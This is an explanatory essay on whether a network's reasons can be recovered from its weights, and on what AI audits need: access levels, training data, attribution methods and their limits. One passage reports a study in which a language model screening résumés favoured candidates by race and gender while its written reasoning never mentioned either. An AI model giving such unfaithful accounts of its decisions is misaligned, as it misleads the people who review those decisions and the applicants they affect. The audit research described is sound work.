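# Whether a trained neural network's reasons can be recovered from its weights, and what a regulator should require for an audit

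## What a trained network is, and what it means to ask for its reasons

A neural network is a computer program that uses a set of numbers, called weights, to turn input numbers into output numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such networks to score loan applicants, flag patients at risk and sort résumés. An applicant who is refused a loan, or a regulator who supervises the lender, may well want to know why the network decided as it did. The lender has a file of weights. Researchers disagree about how much of the answer anyone can recover from that file, and about how much they also need the training data and a record of the training.

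The people who build a network start out knowing less about how it works than one might expect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes the company's research on its own Claude models, reports that the strategies a language model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### How training makes a network

A network's architecture is its fixed layout, which specifies how many units (neurons) it has, which units feed which, and what simple operation each one performs. Each connection has a weight, which sets how much the value at one end counts at the other. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat an architecture as a family of possible networks and a particular set of weights as specifying one of them.

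A toy credit scorer is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, the applicant's yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year. Two neurons, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output, which makes six weights in all:

| | Weight on income | Weight on missed payments | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
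| Neuron B | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output neuron also weights and adds, and then squeezes its sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). The lender reads the result as the probability that the applicant will repay. For someone who earns $30,000 and missed two payments, the steps are:

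- Neuron A: 1.0 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.0
- Neuron B: −0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 1.5
- Sum at the output: 0.6 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 1.5 = −0.3
- Score: 1 / (1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.43

A lender that approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above would refuse this applicant, whose score is just below that. The lender chooses this cut-off, and it is not one of the six weights.

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the scores are useless. The developer then supplies training data on past applicants, each labelled 1 if they repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. A common choice for this kind of network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. If the applicant above repaid, the loss is −ln 0.43, or about 0.85. The loss would be zero if the network had given the true outcome a probability of 1.

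Gradient descent is the usual way to bring the loss down. For each weight, it works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly (the gradient), and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. For the weight from neuron B to the output, the gradient is (score − label) × the value of neuron B, or (0.43 − 1) × 1.5, which is about −0.86. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from −1.0 to about −0.91. The other five weights move by the same rule, and afterwards the network gives the same applicant a score of 0.74. If the label had recorded a default, one step would have lowered the score to 0.21. The updated score therefore depends heavily on the label somebody entered, and on what that person counted as a default.

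A real training run repeats this step over many examples, and the developer periodically saves the state of the run as a checkpoint. A complete checkpoint holds more than the weights. After training, the developer tests the network on a test set, which is a set of examples not used in training. Stein and Raidl note that if the network does badly, researchers change the settings and train again, so several networks may be discarded before one is released.

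Size separates the toy from the networks in actual use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that after training it has millions of weights.

### Four questions in one

The question "Why did the network refuse this applicant?" can be about mechanism, the input, origin or legitimacy. A good answer in one of these senses may not answer the question in another.

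Mechanism concerns the internal steps that produced the output. For the toy network, the four lines of arithmetic are a complete answer. Setting neuron B to zero and leaving the rest alone raises the score from 0.43 to 0.77, which shows that B mattered. The evidence consists of the architecture, the weights and the input, plus the ability to run the network and alter its parts. One could explain any prediction by listing every function the network applies, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, but for a large network nobody could use the list. A useful answer has to be much shorter than the computation and still true of it. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, calls for methods that group the low-level steps into a few causes that a person can follow.

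An applicant is more likely to ask what would have had to be different about the input. In the toy network, the score would have been 0.51 with $3,000 more income and 0.82 with one fewer missed payment, and either would have meant approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people answers of this kind, based on the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs $3,000 against a missed payment, and they acknowledge that philosophers have long debated such measures of distance without agreeing. Anyone who can submit altered applications and read the results can collect this evidence without seeing the weights.

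This question has variants. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes why-questions as contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, add the case of two similar-looking applicants who get different decisions, where people ask why in order to find out whether the lender is consistent.

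Origin means what in training gave the network its rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018) retell the best-known example in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications of pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma did fare better in the hospital data, because they watched their breathing and came in early, and because the staff then treated them as high-risk and gave them faster, more focused care. Inspecting the model revealed the rule and the data confirmed it, but explaining it required knowledge of how the hospitals worked.

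Evidence about origin therefore includes the examples and labels, the code and settings, and the decisions people made while building the network. Selbst and Barocas describe two lenders, one training a model to predict profit per applicant and the other to predict default. The lenders will end up with different rules because they set different targets. Chance also plays a part. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing the method for drawing the random starting weights changed the error on the test set by up to 12%.

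The remaining question is legitimacy, or whether the rule is an acceptable ground for the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction for human action between normative reasons, which favour or justify an act, and motivating reasons, which the agent takes to justify it and acts on. No measurement of a network yields a normative reason. Legitimacy has to be judged from law, policy and the purpose of the decision, though answers to the other questions often inform that judgement.

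Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Suppose a hiring network learns this pattern, and the pattern holds. An auditor might know the exact rule and where it came from, and still have to decide whether an employer may reject applicants because of their browser. One can also condemn a use of a model without examining the model. For example, a predatory lender could use a sound prediction of default to find people who will accept an inflated interest rate.

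### Faithful and plausible explanations

When people ask for a network's reasons, they usually get a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the decision produced by applying a separate method to the trained network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two qualities such an explanation can have. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A refusal letter that blames the applicant's short credit history would be plausible but not faithful for the toy network, which receives no information about the length of anyone's credit history.

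Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test whether they are faithful, since a person who could tell would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would not show how it works.

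A model's written reasons can fail in the same way. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11% more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés when the signal changed, and the model's written reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of those cases.

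Faithfulness probably comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the computation loses something, so a critic who searches long enough will find inputs on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. They also hold supposedly "inherently interpretable" models to the same tests as post-hoc methods.

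### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access determines which of these questions they can investigate. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box" in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that rigorous audits require more than queries. The last column below applies these terms to the toy lender.

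| Access | What the auditor can reach | What it could show about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | One missed payment fewer turns "refuse" into "approve" |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities or the outputs of certain neurons | The score was 0.43, close to the cut-off |
| White-box | All weights, internal values and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | With neuron B at zero, the network approves |
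| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | What the lender counted as a default when labelling past loans |

A black-box audit can find only the behavior its queries bring out, as tests for hiring bias show. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a well-known field experiment on discrimination by giving models identical résumés under different names and comparing the answers. Karvonen and Marks used the same approach and found almost no bias when the prompts were simple and included an instruction to be fair. When they kept that instruction but added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, they found gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

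Karvonen and Marks had white-box access to four open models, so they could also change the models' internal values. They averaged these values over inputs that signalled each group, took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or gender, and shifted the values along that direction to a neutral midpoint. This correction typically reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also worked on résumés whose only signal of race was an affiliation with a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal other things, such as prestige and region. But the correction for race was derived from entirely separate data and still removed much of the gap, which is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race and using it.

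Outside-the-box access matters when the fault may lie in how the model was made. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and prompts for a malicious instruction. An outside regulator sees only what the assistant said. The model's supplier also has the data from later rounds of training and can test whether someone tampered with that data.

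Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the supplier's position "white-box", because they count training data as part of white-box access, and they use "grey-box" for the firm with its logs. Casper and colleagues would put both the data and the logs outside the box. A rule that grants "white-box access" may or may not cover the training data, depending on the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative, each including the one before, and outside-the-box access as separate, so an auditor could have all the weights and no documents, or the reverse.

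*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes access to a model from information about it, and adds a third factor, the time an evaluator gets. It reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access, limited information, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

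## The argument that weights without training data and methods leave a model unexplained

An auditor could have every weight of a network, and permission to run and alter it, and still know nothing about how anyone made it. Some researchers hold that such an auditor can't explain the network, however long they study the weights. Lillicrap and Kording gave the fullest early version of this argument in 2019. Their subject was how to study brains, and they used artificial networks as the easier case, since researchers can see every part of one and run any experiment on it. Applied to a network that someone has to audit, the argument runs roughly as follows:

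1. The architecture and weights describe a trained network completely, but explaining it takes a description short enough for a person to grasp.
2. Nobody has such a description for a network that performs a complicated task, and there may not be one.
3. People can grasp how developers made the network, because the architecture, loss function and learning rule fit on a few pages.
4. The weights don't reveal which data and methods produced them, or what the outputs stand for.
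5. So someone who has the weights but lacks the training data and methods can't explain the network.

The first three premises come from Lillicrap and Kording. The fourth is an addition that the conclusion needs, because an auditor who could work out the data and methods from the weights wouldn't need anyone to supply them. Lillicrap and Kording are more cautious than step 5. They say only that "for the moment" the best understanding of networks comes from how they develop and learn.

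### Does an explanation have to be short?

The claim of completeness in premise 1 is hard to dispute. But Lillicrap and Kording report that nobody they know feels they understand how a large image classifier works. They write that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and operations.

The claim that an explanation has to be short is less obvious. Lillicrap and Kording defend it by pointing to what a compact description lets people do. Someone who understands a learning method can produce variants of it and apply them to new problems, whereas the weights of a finished network are of little use beyond the task it already performs. They ask the reader to imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone who doesn't know how learning works.

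This is an engineer's test of understanding. A regulator seldom wants to build a better credit scorer, and might settle for a description that helps predict what the scorer will do or find its mistakes. Lillicrap and Kording concede that humans or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems with no compact description, but they don't think anyone has yet.

### Compressibility, from tic-tac-toe to Go

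Premise 2 depends on compressibility, meaning how much one can shorten the description of a system and still describe something that works. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of priority, never loses, so the rules can replace a table listing the right reply to every position. They estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge how good a position is.

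How hard a game is to summarise depends more on how the useful knowledge is spread across rules than on the number of possible games. Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps, has a one-line winning strategy no matter how many counters there are. In tic-tac-toe, three rules contain all the useful knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording argue that in Go the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that after one writes down any small number of rules, the remaining rules still carry a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success. A description of a Go network short enough to read would probably describe a much weaker player.

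Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any network that deals with the everyday world, because so much of that world consists of peculiarities. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, often appear in the hands of children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that encodes them must have learned them from its training data, and a summary that left them out would no longer describe that network.

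Their evidence comes from attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Researchers could not readily shrink them below about 100,000 weights, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read. But failed attempts up to 2019 don't show that the task is impossible. Lindsay (2020) replied in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* that more condensed descriptions seem possible. One training method finds networks that work as well as the full-sized ones with a fraction of the weights, and in another study researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. These results show that the weights contain a lot of redundancy, but they fall well short of a readable description, since 5% of ten million weights is still half a million numbers.

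Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find a compact description. They imagine an intermediate language in which people could describe how a trained network works, and even write a powerful one without training it. There is some hope from physics, where temperature and pressure summarise a gas without the need to track each atom. They doubt that the comparison holds for brains, because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of a lifetime. Researchers have since made real progress in reading mechanisms out of weights, so premise 2 is best treated as a claim about the current state of research that could go out of date.

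How far the premise holds also depends on the task. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people should be good at modelling the simple parts of the world. Scoring loans from twenty numbers may well be closer in complexity to tic-tac-toe than to Go.

### Having the recipe and understanding the training

Premise 3 is that people understand how developers make networks. Recent philosophical work gives reasons to doubt this. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which occurs when people don't know which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which occurs when they don't understand how the weights change during training. Learning opacity can affect even a network's designers, who have full access to the training process.

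A researcher who has the learning algorithm, the settings, the training data and the source code has a complete representation of the training run. According to Stein and Raidl, the researcher may still lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the typical consequences of a choice without exact calculation, and so to steer the process. Experts often have to run the training to find out even roughly what a different way of drawing the starting weights will do.

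Stein and Raidl trace this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as weather or animal populations. One is the sensitivity to starting weights, and another is feedback. In the toy credit scorer, the update to one weight depended on the score, which depended on all six weights. Each update therefore changes the conditions for the next, and researchers struggle to find a manageable theory of how a realistic network's weights evolve. They rely on experiments instead, but it is hard to draw general conclusions from a limited number of runs.

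Networks are also sensitive to small changes in their training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to a single training image flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The change was too slight to see, so an auditor with the complete dataset could have looked at that image and missed it. The order of the examples matters too. In another experiment Stein and Raidl cite, researchers trained a network first on simple shapes and then on more varied ones, and its accuracy on new images depended on when they switched.

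A related difficulty concerns the features a network picks out from its inputs. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a 2026 philosophy of science paper, compares features that scientists construct by hand with those constructed by a machine. A scientist who derives cortical thickness from brain scans can justify each step by the standards of the discipline. Machine-made features may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, and it is hard to trace how they came about.

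This suggests that premise 3 is true only in a limited sense. A few pages of code explain how networks of a certain kind can learn, but not how a particular dataset led to a particular set of weights. The recipe is also short partly because it refers to the data without including it, and if the weights are too long to count as an explanation, so is the training data. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a listener could hear every image and label read out and still not grasp the whole. Lindsay calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether summary statistics might replace it.

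The case for wanting the data and methods is therefore stronger if it doesn't depend on anyone understanding them as a whole. An auditor who doesn't understand the entire training process can still use them to look up what a label meant, or to retrain the network without some of the examples. Both tasks require information that may be missing from the weights.

### Two datasets that give the same weights

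The simplest example of missing information needs only a straight line. Suppose two lenders each score applicants with the formula y = a + bx, where x is the number of years the applicant has been a customer, and a and b are the weights. Both lenders use least squares, which chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. They have different data:

| | Examples (x, label) | What the label records | Fitted line | Label minus line |
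|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) | Amount repaid, in thousands of dollars | y = 1 + x | 0, 0, 0 |
| Lender B | (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) | A loan officer's past rating, from 0 to 4 | y = 1 + x | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

Lender A's three points lie exactly on the line. For lender B, the average x is 1 and the average label is 2. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x:

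b = [(−1)(−2) + (−1)(0) + (1)(0) + (1)(2)] / [1 + 1 + 1 + 1] = 4/4 = 1

The intercept is then a = 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, and lender B has the same two weights as lender A.

Both models give a score of 3 to someone who has been a customer for two years. Lender A's score predicts that the customer will repay $3,000, while lender B's predicts that the loan officer would have given the customer a 3. If the officer favoured long-standing customers out of habit, lender B's model continues the habit, while lender A's reflects higher repayments by such customers. Nothing in the weights distinguishes the two cases. The weights also don't show that the line fits lender A's data perfectly but misses every one of lender B's examples by a full point.

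Infinitely many other datasets would give this line. A dataset will give it if x takes at least two different values, the errors around the line add up to zero, and the products of each error and its x also add up to zero.

A record of the training run would supply some of the missing information, but not all of it. Suppose both lenders had reached the line by gradient descent on the average squared error, starting with both weights at zero and with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, lender A's weights would be a = 0.40 and b = 0.53, and lender B's would be a = 0.40 and b = 0.60. An auditor could therefore tell the datasets apart from an early checkpoint, though not from the final weights. But no checkpoint could show whether the labels were repayments or ratings, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers stand for. The auditor would need documentation, or someone who knows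 where the labels came from, to find that out.

### Does the example carry over to large networks?

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that weights reveal nothing about the training data. Although two weights can't hold much information about a dataset, millions can hold a good deal more. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a 2026 analysis of how models store training material, describes training as building a compressed representation of the data, some of which remains encoded in the weights.

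*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding data that would have a similar effect in training to the original data, even when none of the original is known. The method uses a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on more specialised data, and searches a large public collection for texts that would push the weights in the observed direction. A news classifier trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected texts and 88% for the expert benchmark. This is useful evidence about what a network learned from, but it doesn't establish which examples the developer used.

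*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduced the term "forging" for replacing the examples in a training log with different ones that lead to nearly the same weights. For linear regression, *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that infinitely many examples, which form two continuous curves, produce exactly the same update as a given example.

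Substitution is much harder in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point out that a forged image must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding a valid batch with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible even for fairly simple models. So the weights of a large network probably rule out most proposed datasets without identifying the true one.

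A model can tell from a network's weights that certain outputs belong together and still be wrong about what each one stands for. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. One classifier sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Ahmed renumbered its outputs so that the vehicles moved to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude worked out that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the benchmark's usual order and got every name wrong. For example, it took output 2 for "bird" when it was "airplane".

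Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found a similar split using the same model. Claude read the middle layers of three small language models, trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters. In all 15 runs it identified the component that copies earlier text but gave the training language as English. Part of the failure may be due to Claude, since GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts in the study Kundu was replicating. Ahmed's results also come mostly from single runs.

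An auditor who could run Ahmed's classifier could easily identify its aeroplane output by showing it photographs of aeroplanes and seeing which output responds. This works because anyone can check what is in a photograph. The same method would not work on the two lenders' models, because no application an auditor could submit would reveal whether a score of 3 means dollars or a rating.

### The asthma rule

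The pneumonia model mentioned earlier shows the same gap in a real case, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in more detail. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, the network would rate the patient who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight.

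The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that care.

The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks had too. They knew of ways to repair this, such as retraining without asthmatics, but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

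Supporters of the argument can point out that a negative weight on asthma looks the same whether asthma itself protects patients or the treatment they receive does. But the training data would not have shown which was true either. The 46 inputs in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed cover each patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not their treatment. A regulator that asked only for the weights and the dataset might therefore have missed the explanation.

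The other side can reply that the problem came to light when people read a model. In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) considers the data "much too difficult to fully understand" and concludes that developers should make the model as intelligible as possible. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built such a model from data on 14,199 patients. It adds up 56 terms, each of which a doctor can view as a graph or heat map. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with, which counts against premise 2 for tasks with a few dozen inputs. It found the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, probably for similar reasons. Researchers on the 1990s project had noticed neither association.

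One graph in the new model could be understood only by looking at the data. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heartbeats and didn't vary between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The graph was flat in that range because the dataset contained no recorded heart rates there, so it isn't evidence that heart rate makes no difference within the range. Whoever prepared the dataset had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

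Even when the asthma rule is fully explained, whether the model is good depends on its use. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as correct for insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment.

### Replies to the argument

Those who think the weights suffice are right that the training data play no part when the network makes a decision. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) states that a network's weights, combined with its architecture, "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions". If a lender deleted all its training data, its network would still give each applicant the same score as before. Whatever in the network produced a refusal must therefore be present in the architecture and weights, and an auditor who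 examines the training data or methods instead is studying how the network came to be.

This seems right but incomplete, because people have good reasons to ask about the past, as Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) argue in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, using caffeine as an example. Caffeine keeps people awake because it resembles adenosine closely enough to occupy its receptors in the brain. That doesn't explain why coffee plants make caffeine, which they evolved as a defence against insects, whose brain chemistry partly resembles ours. Kaznatcheev and Kording discuss how learning algorithms evolved across the whole field, but the distinction between how a trait works and why it exists also applies to single networks, such as the two lenders' models, which work in exactly the same way but exist for different reasons.

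A recipe also explains a kind of model, whereas an applicant wants to know about one decision. The same few pages of code could train a network that approves the applicant and another that refuses. Adding the dataset is of limited help, because it may contain millions of examples and the applicant's case may depend on a few of them or on none in particular. Methods exist for tracing an output back to training examples, but they generally need the weights as well as the data. This objection looks decisive against the view that a recipe could explain an individual refusal, but Lillicrap and Kording don't hold that view. They value the recipe because it allows people to reproduce working systems and to predict and control what similar ones will do.

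Records can also be missing or wrong about the model in use. A lender might lose them, keep them for an older version, or fail to note a later round of training. It might also falsify them, as research on forging illustrates. Suliman and colleagues found that existing forgeries are easy to detect because recomputing the training steps often reveals discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise. But this check requires checkpoints and the means to rerun the steps, so an auditor who has only a written description of the data can't perform it. The weights determine what happens to applicants even when the records disagree with them, which is a strong reason to test the records against the model. Still, the weights lack the missing information about labels.

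Finally, a long description can still be useful. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code by finding the part they need. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Fewer than 100 typically matter for any one patient, and a doctor can sort them by how much they add to the risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top of the list included 40 hospital visits in total and 19 inpatient stays in the past year.

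This is a good answer to premise 1 for models built this way. These models add their terms together, so a doctor can consider each one separately. But the parts of a neural network act on one another, and it is harder to know which ones can safely be ignored.

### Which "why" the argument reaches

The argument is right about how a network came to have its rule. The weights of a large network contain clues about the training data, but they don't establish which data the developer used or what the labels recorded, and a full explanation needs both. The argument also bears on whether using the rule is legitimate. For example, whether a lender may refuse someone over a low score depends partly on whether the score predicts repayment or repeats an official's opinion. Training records can show which it does, but law and policy determine whether the refusal is acceptable.

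The argument is much weaker for mechanism, where it amounts to a prediction that people won't work out from the weights how complicated networks operate. Anyone who does so will have refuted that part of the argument. The argument doesn't apply at all to the question about the input, because a customer of either lender could learn from altered applications that one more year adds one point to the score.

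## Explaining a single decision after the fact, and where the explanations fail

Testing altered applications is easy when the score depends on a single input. But a commercial credit model may have dozens of inputs, and the effect of one often depends on the values of the others. For these models, developers usually use feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe attribution as close to a default in credit risk management. US lenders have a practical reason to want such numbers, because the law requires them to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal.

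### How the methods divide up a score

The most widely used methods explain the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, which can come from one reference applicant or a whole population.

The applicant in the earlier toy credit scorer example earns $30,000 and missed two payments. We can compare this applicant with a baseline applicant who earns $50,000 and missed none. The sum at the output neuron is easier to work with than the score. The cut-off score of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of zero, so the lender refuses anyone whose sum is negative.

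| Income | Missed payments | Sum at the output |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) | 3.0 |
| $30,000 | 0 (baseline) | 1.8 |
| $50,000 (baseline) | 2 | 1.9 |
| $30,000 | 2 | −0.3 |

The applicant's sum is 3.3 below the baseline's. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides this gap among the features. It switches them one at a time from the baseline's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect. Income lowers the sum by 1.2 if switched first and by 2.2 if switched second, so its share is −1.7. Missed payments lower the sum by 1.1 if switched first and by 2.1 if switched second, so their share is −1.6.

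With p features, the share of feature j is:

share of j = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features. The term f(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the features in S, and no others, switch before j.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) averages these shares over many baseline applicants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) explains that these applicants usually come from the training data. An auditor with the weights but not the training data therefore couldn't reproduce a lender's SHAP values.

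Twenty features have more than a million possible groups, so general-purpose software uses a sample of them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP, the sampling version, matches the exact Shapley values only in the limit of infinitely many samples. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, computes them exactly.

Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

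share of j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the toy network, neuron B outputs zero for the first 62.5% of this path, where the sum changes by 0.6 for each $10,000 of income and by −0.3 for each missed payment. On the rest of the path, these rates are 1.1 and −1.8. Averaging each rate over the whole path and multiplying it by the change in that input gives −1.575 for income and −1.725 for missed payments.

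LIME makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the network, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A close fit would give weights of about 1.1 for each $10,000 of income and −1.8 for each missed payment, but these hold only near this applicant. Removing one missed payment raises the network's score by 1.8, while removing the other as well adds only 0.3.

The main reason for this refusal is income according to the Shapley values, but missed payments according to Integrated Gradients, although both use the same baseline and neither calculation contains an arithmetic error. The choice of baseline matters even more. If the reference applicant earned $40,000, the Shapley values would be −0.85 for income and −1.85 for missed payments, making missed payments the main reason.

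Pratama and Tseng found similar disagreement in a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The ten most important features according to SHAP and LIME overlapped by 80%, but chance alone would give about 59%, since the model had only 17 inputs. The two methods' rankings of the features agreed so weakly that chance could explain the agreement.

### What an attribution leaves out

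SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, which their users often count as strengths. An attribution method is complete if the shares add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline. The toy network's Shapley values pass this check, since −1.7 − 1.6 = −0.3 − 3.0. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.

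When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose the baseline consists of the values 0, 1 and 2, each equally likely, and the applicant is at 1. Three simple models give these results:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Average | Attribution at 1 | Effect of moving from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
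| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| f(x) = 2 − x | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Peak in the middle | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

With f(x) = x, the applicant gets an attribution of zero, although each unit added to x raises the score by 1. With the peaked model, the attribution is +1, but increasing x to 2 would lower the score. An applicant who took the attributions as advice would ignore a feature that matters in the first case and lower their own score in the second.

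People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's overall result.

### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of models, no way of interpreting the numbers, however clever, is guaranteed to beat guessing.

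They set the problem up as a statistical test. The user wants to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to one feature near the applicant. For example, a small increase in income might raise the score or lower it. The user sees the attributions and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that the rule sticks with that description.
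- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second description, that the rule switches to it.

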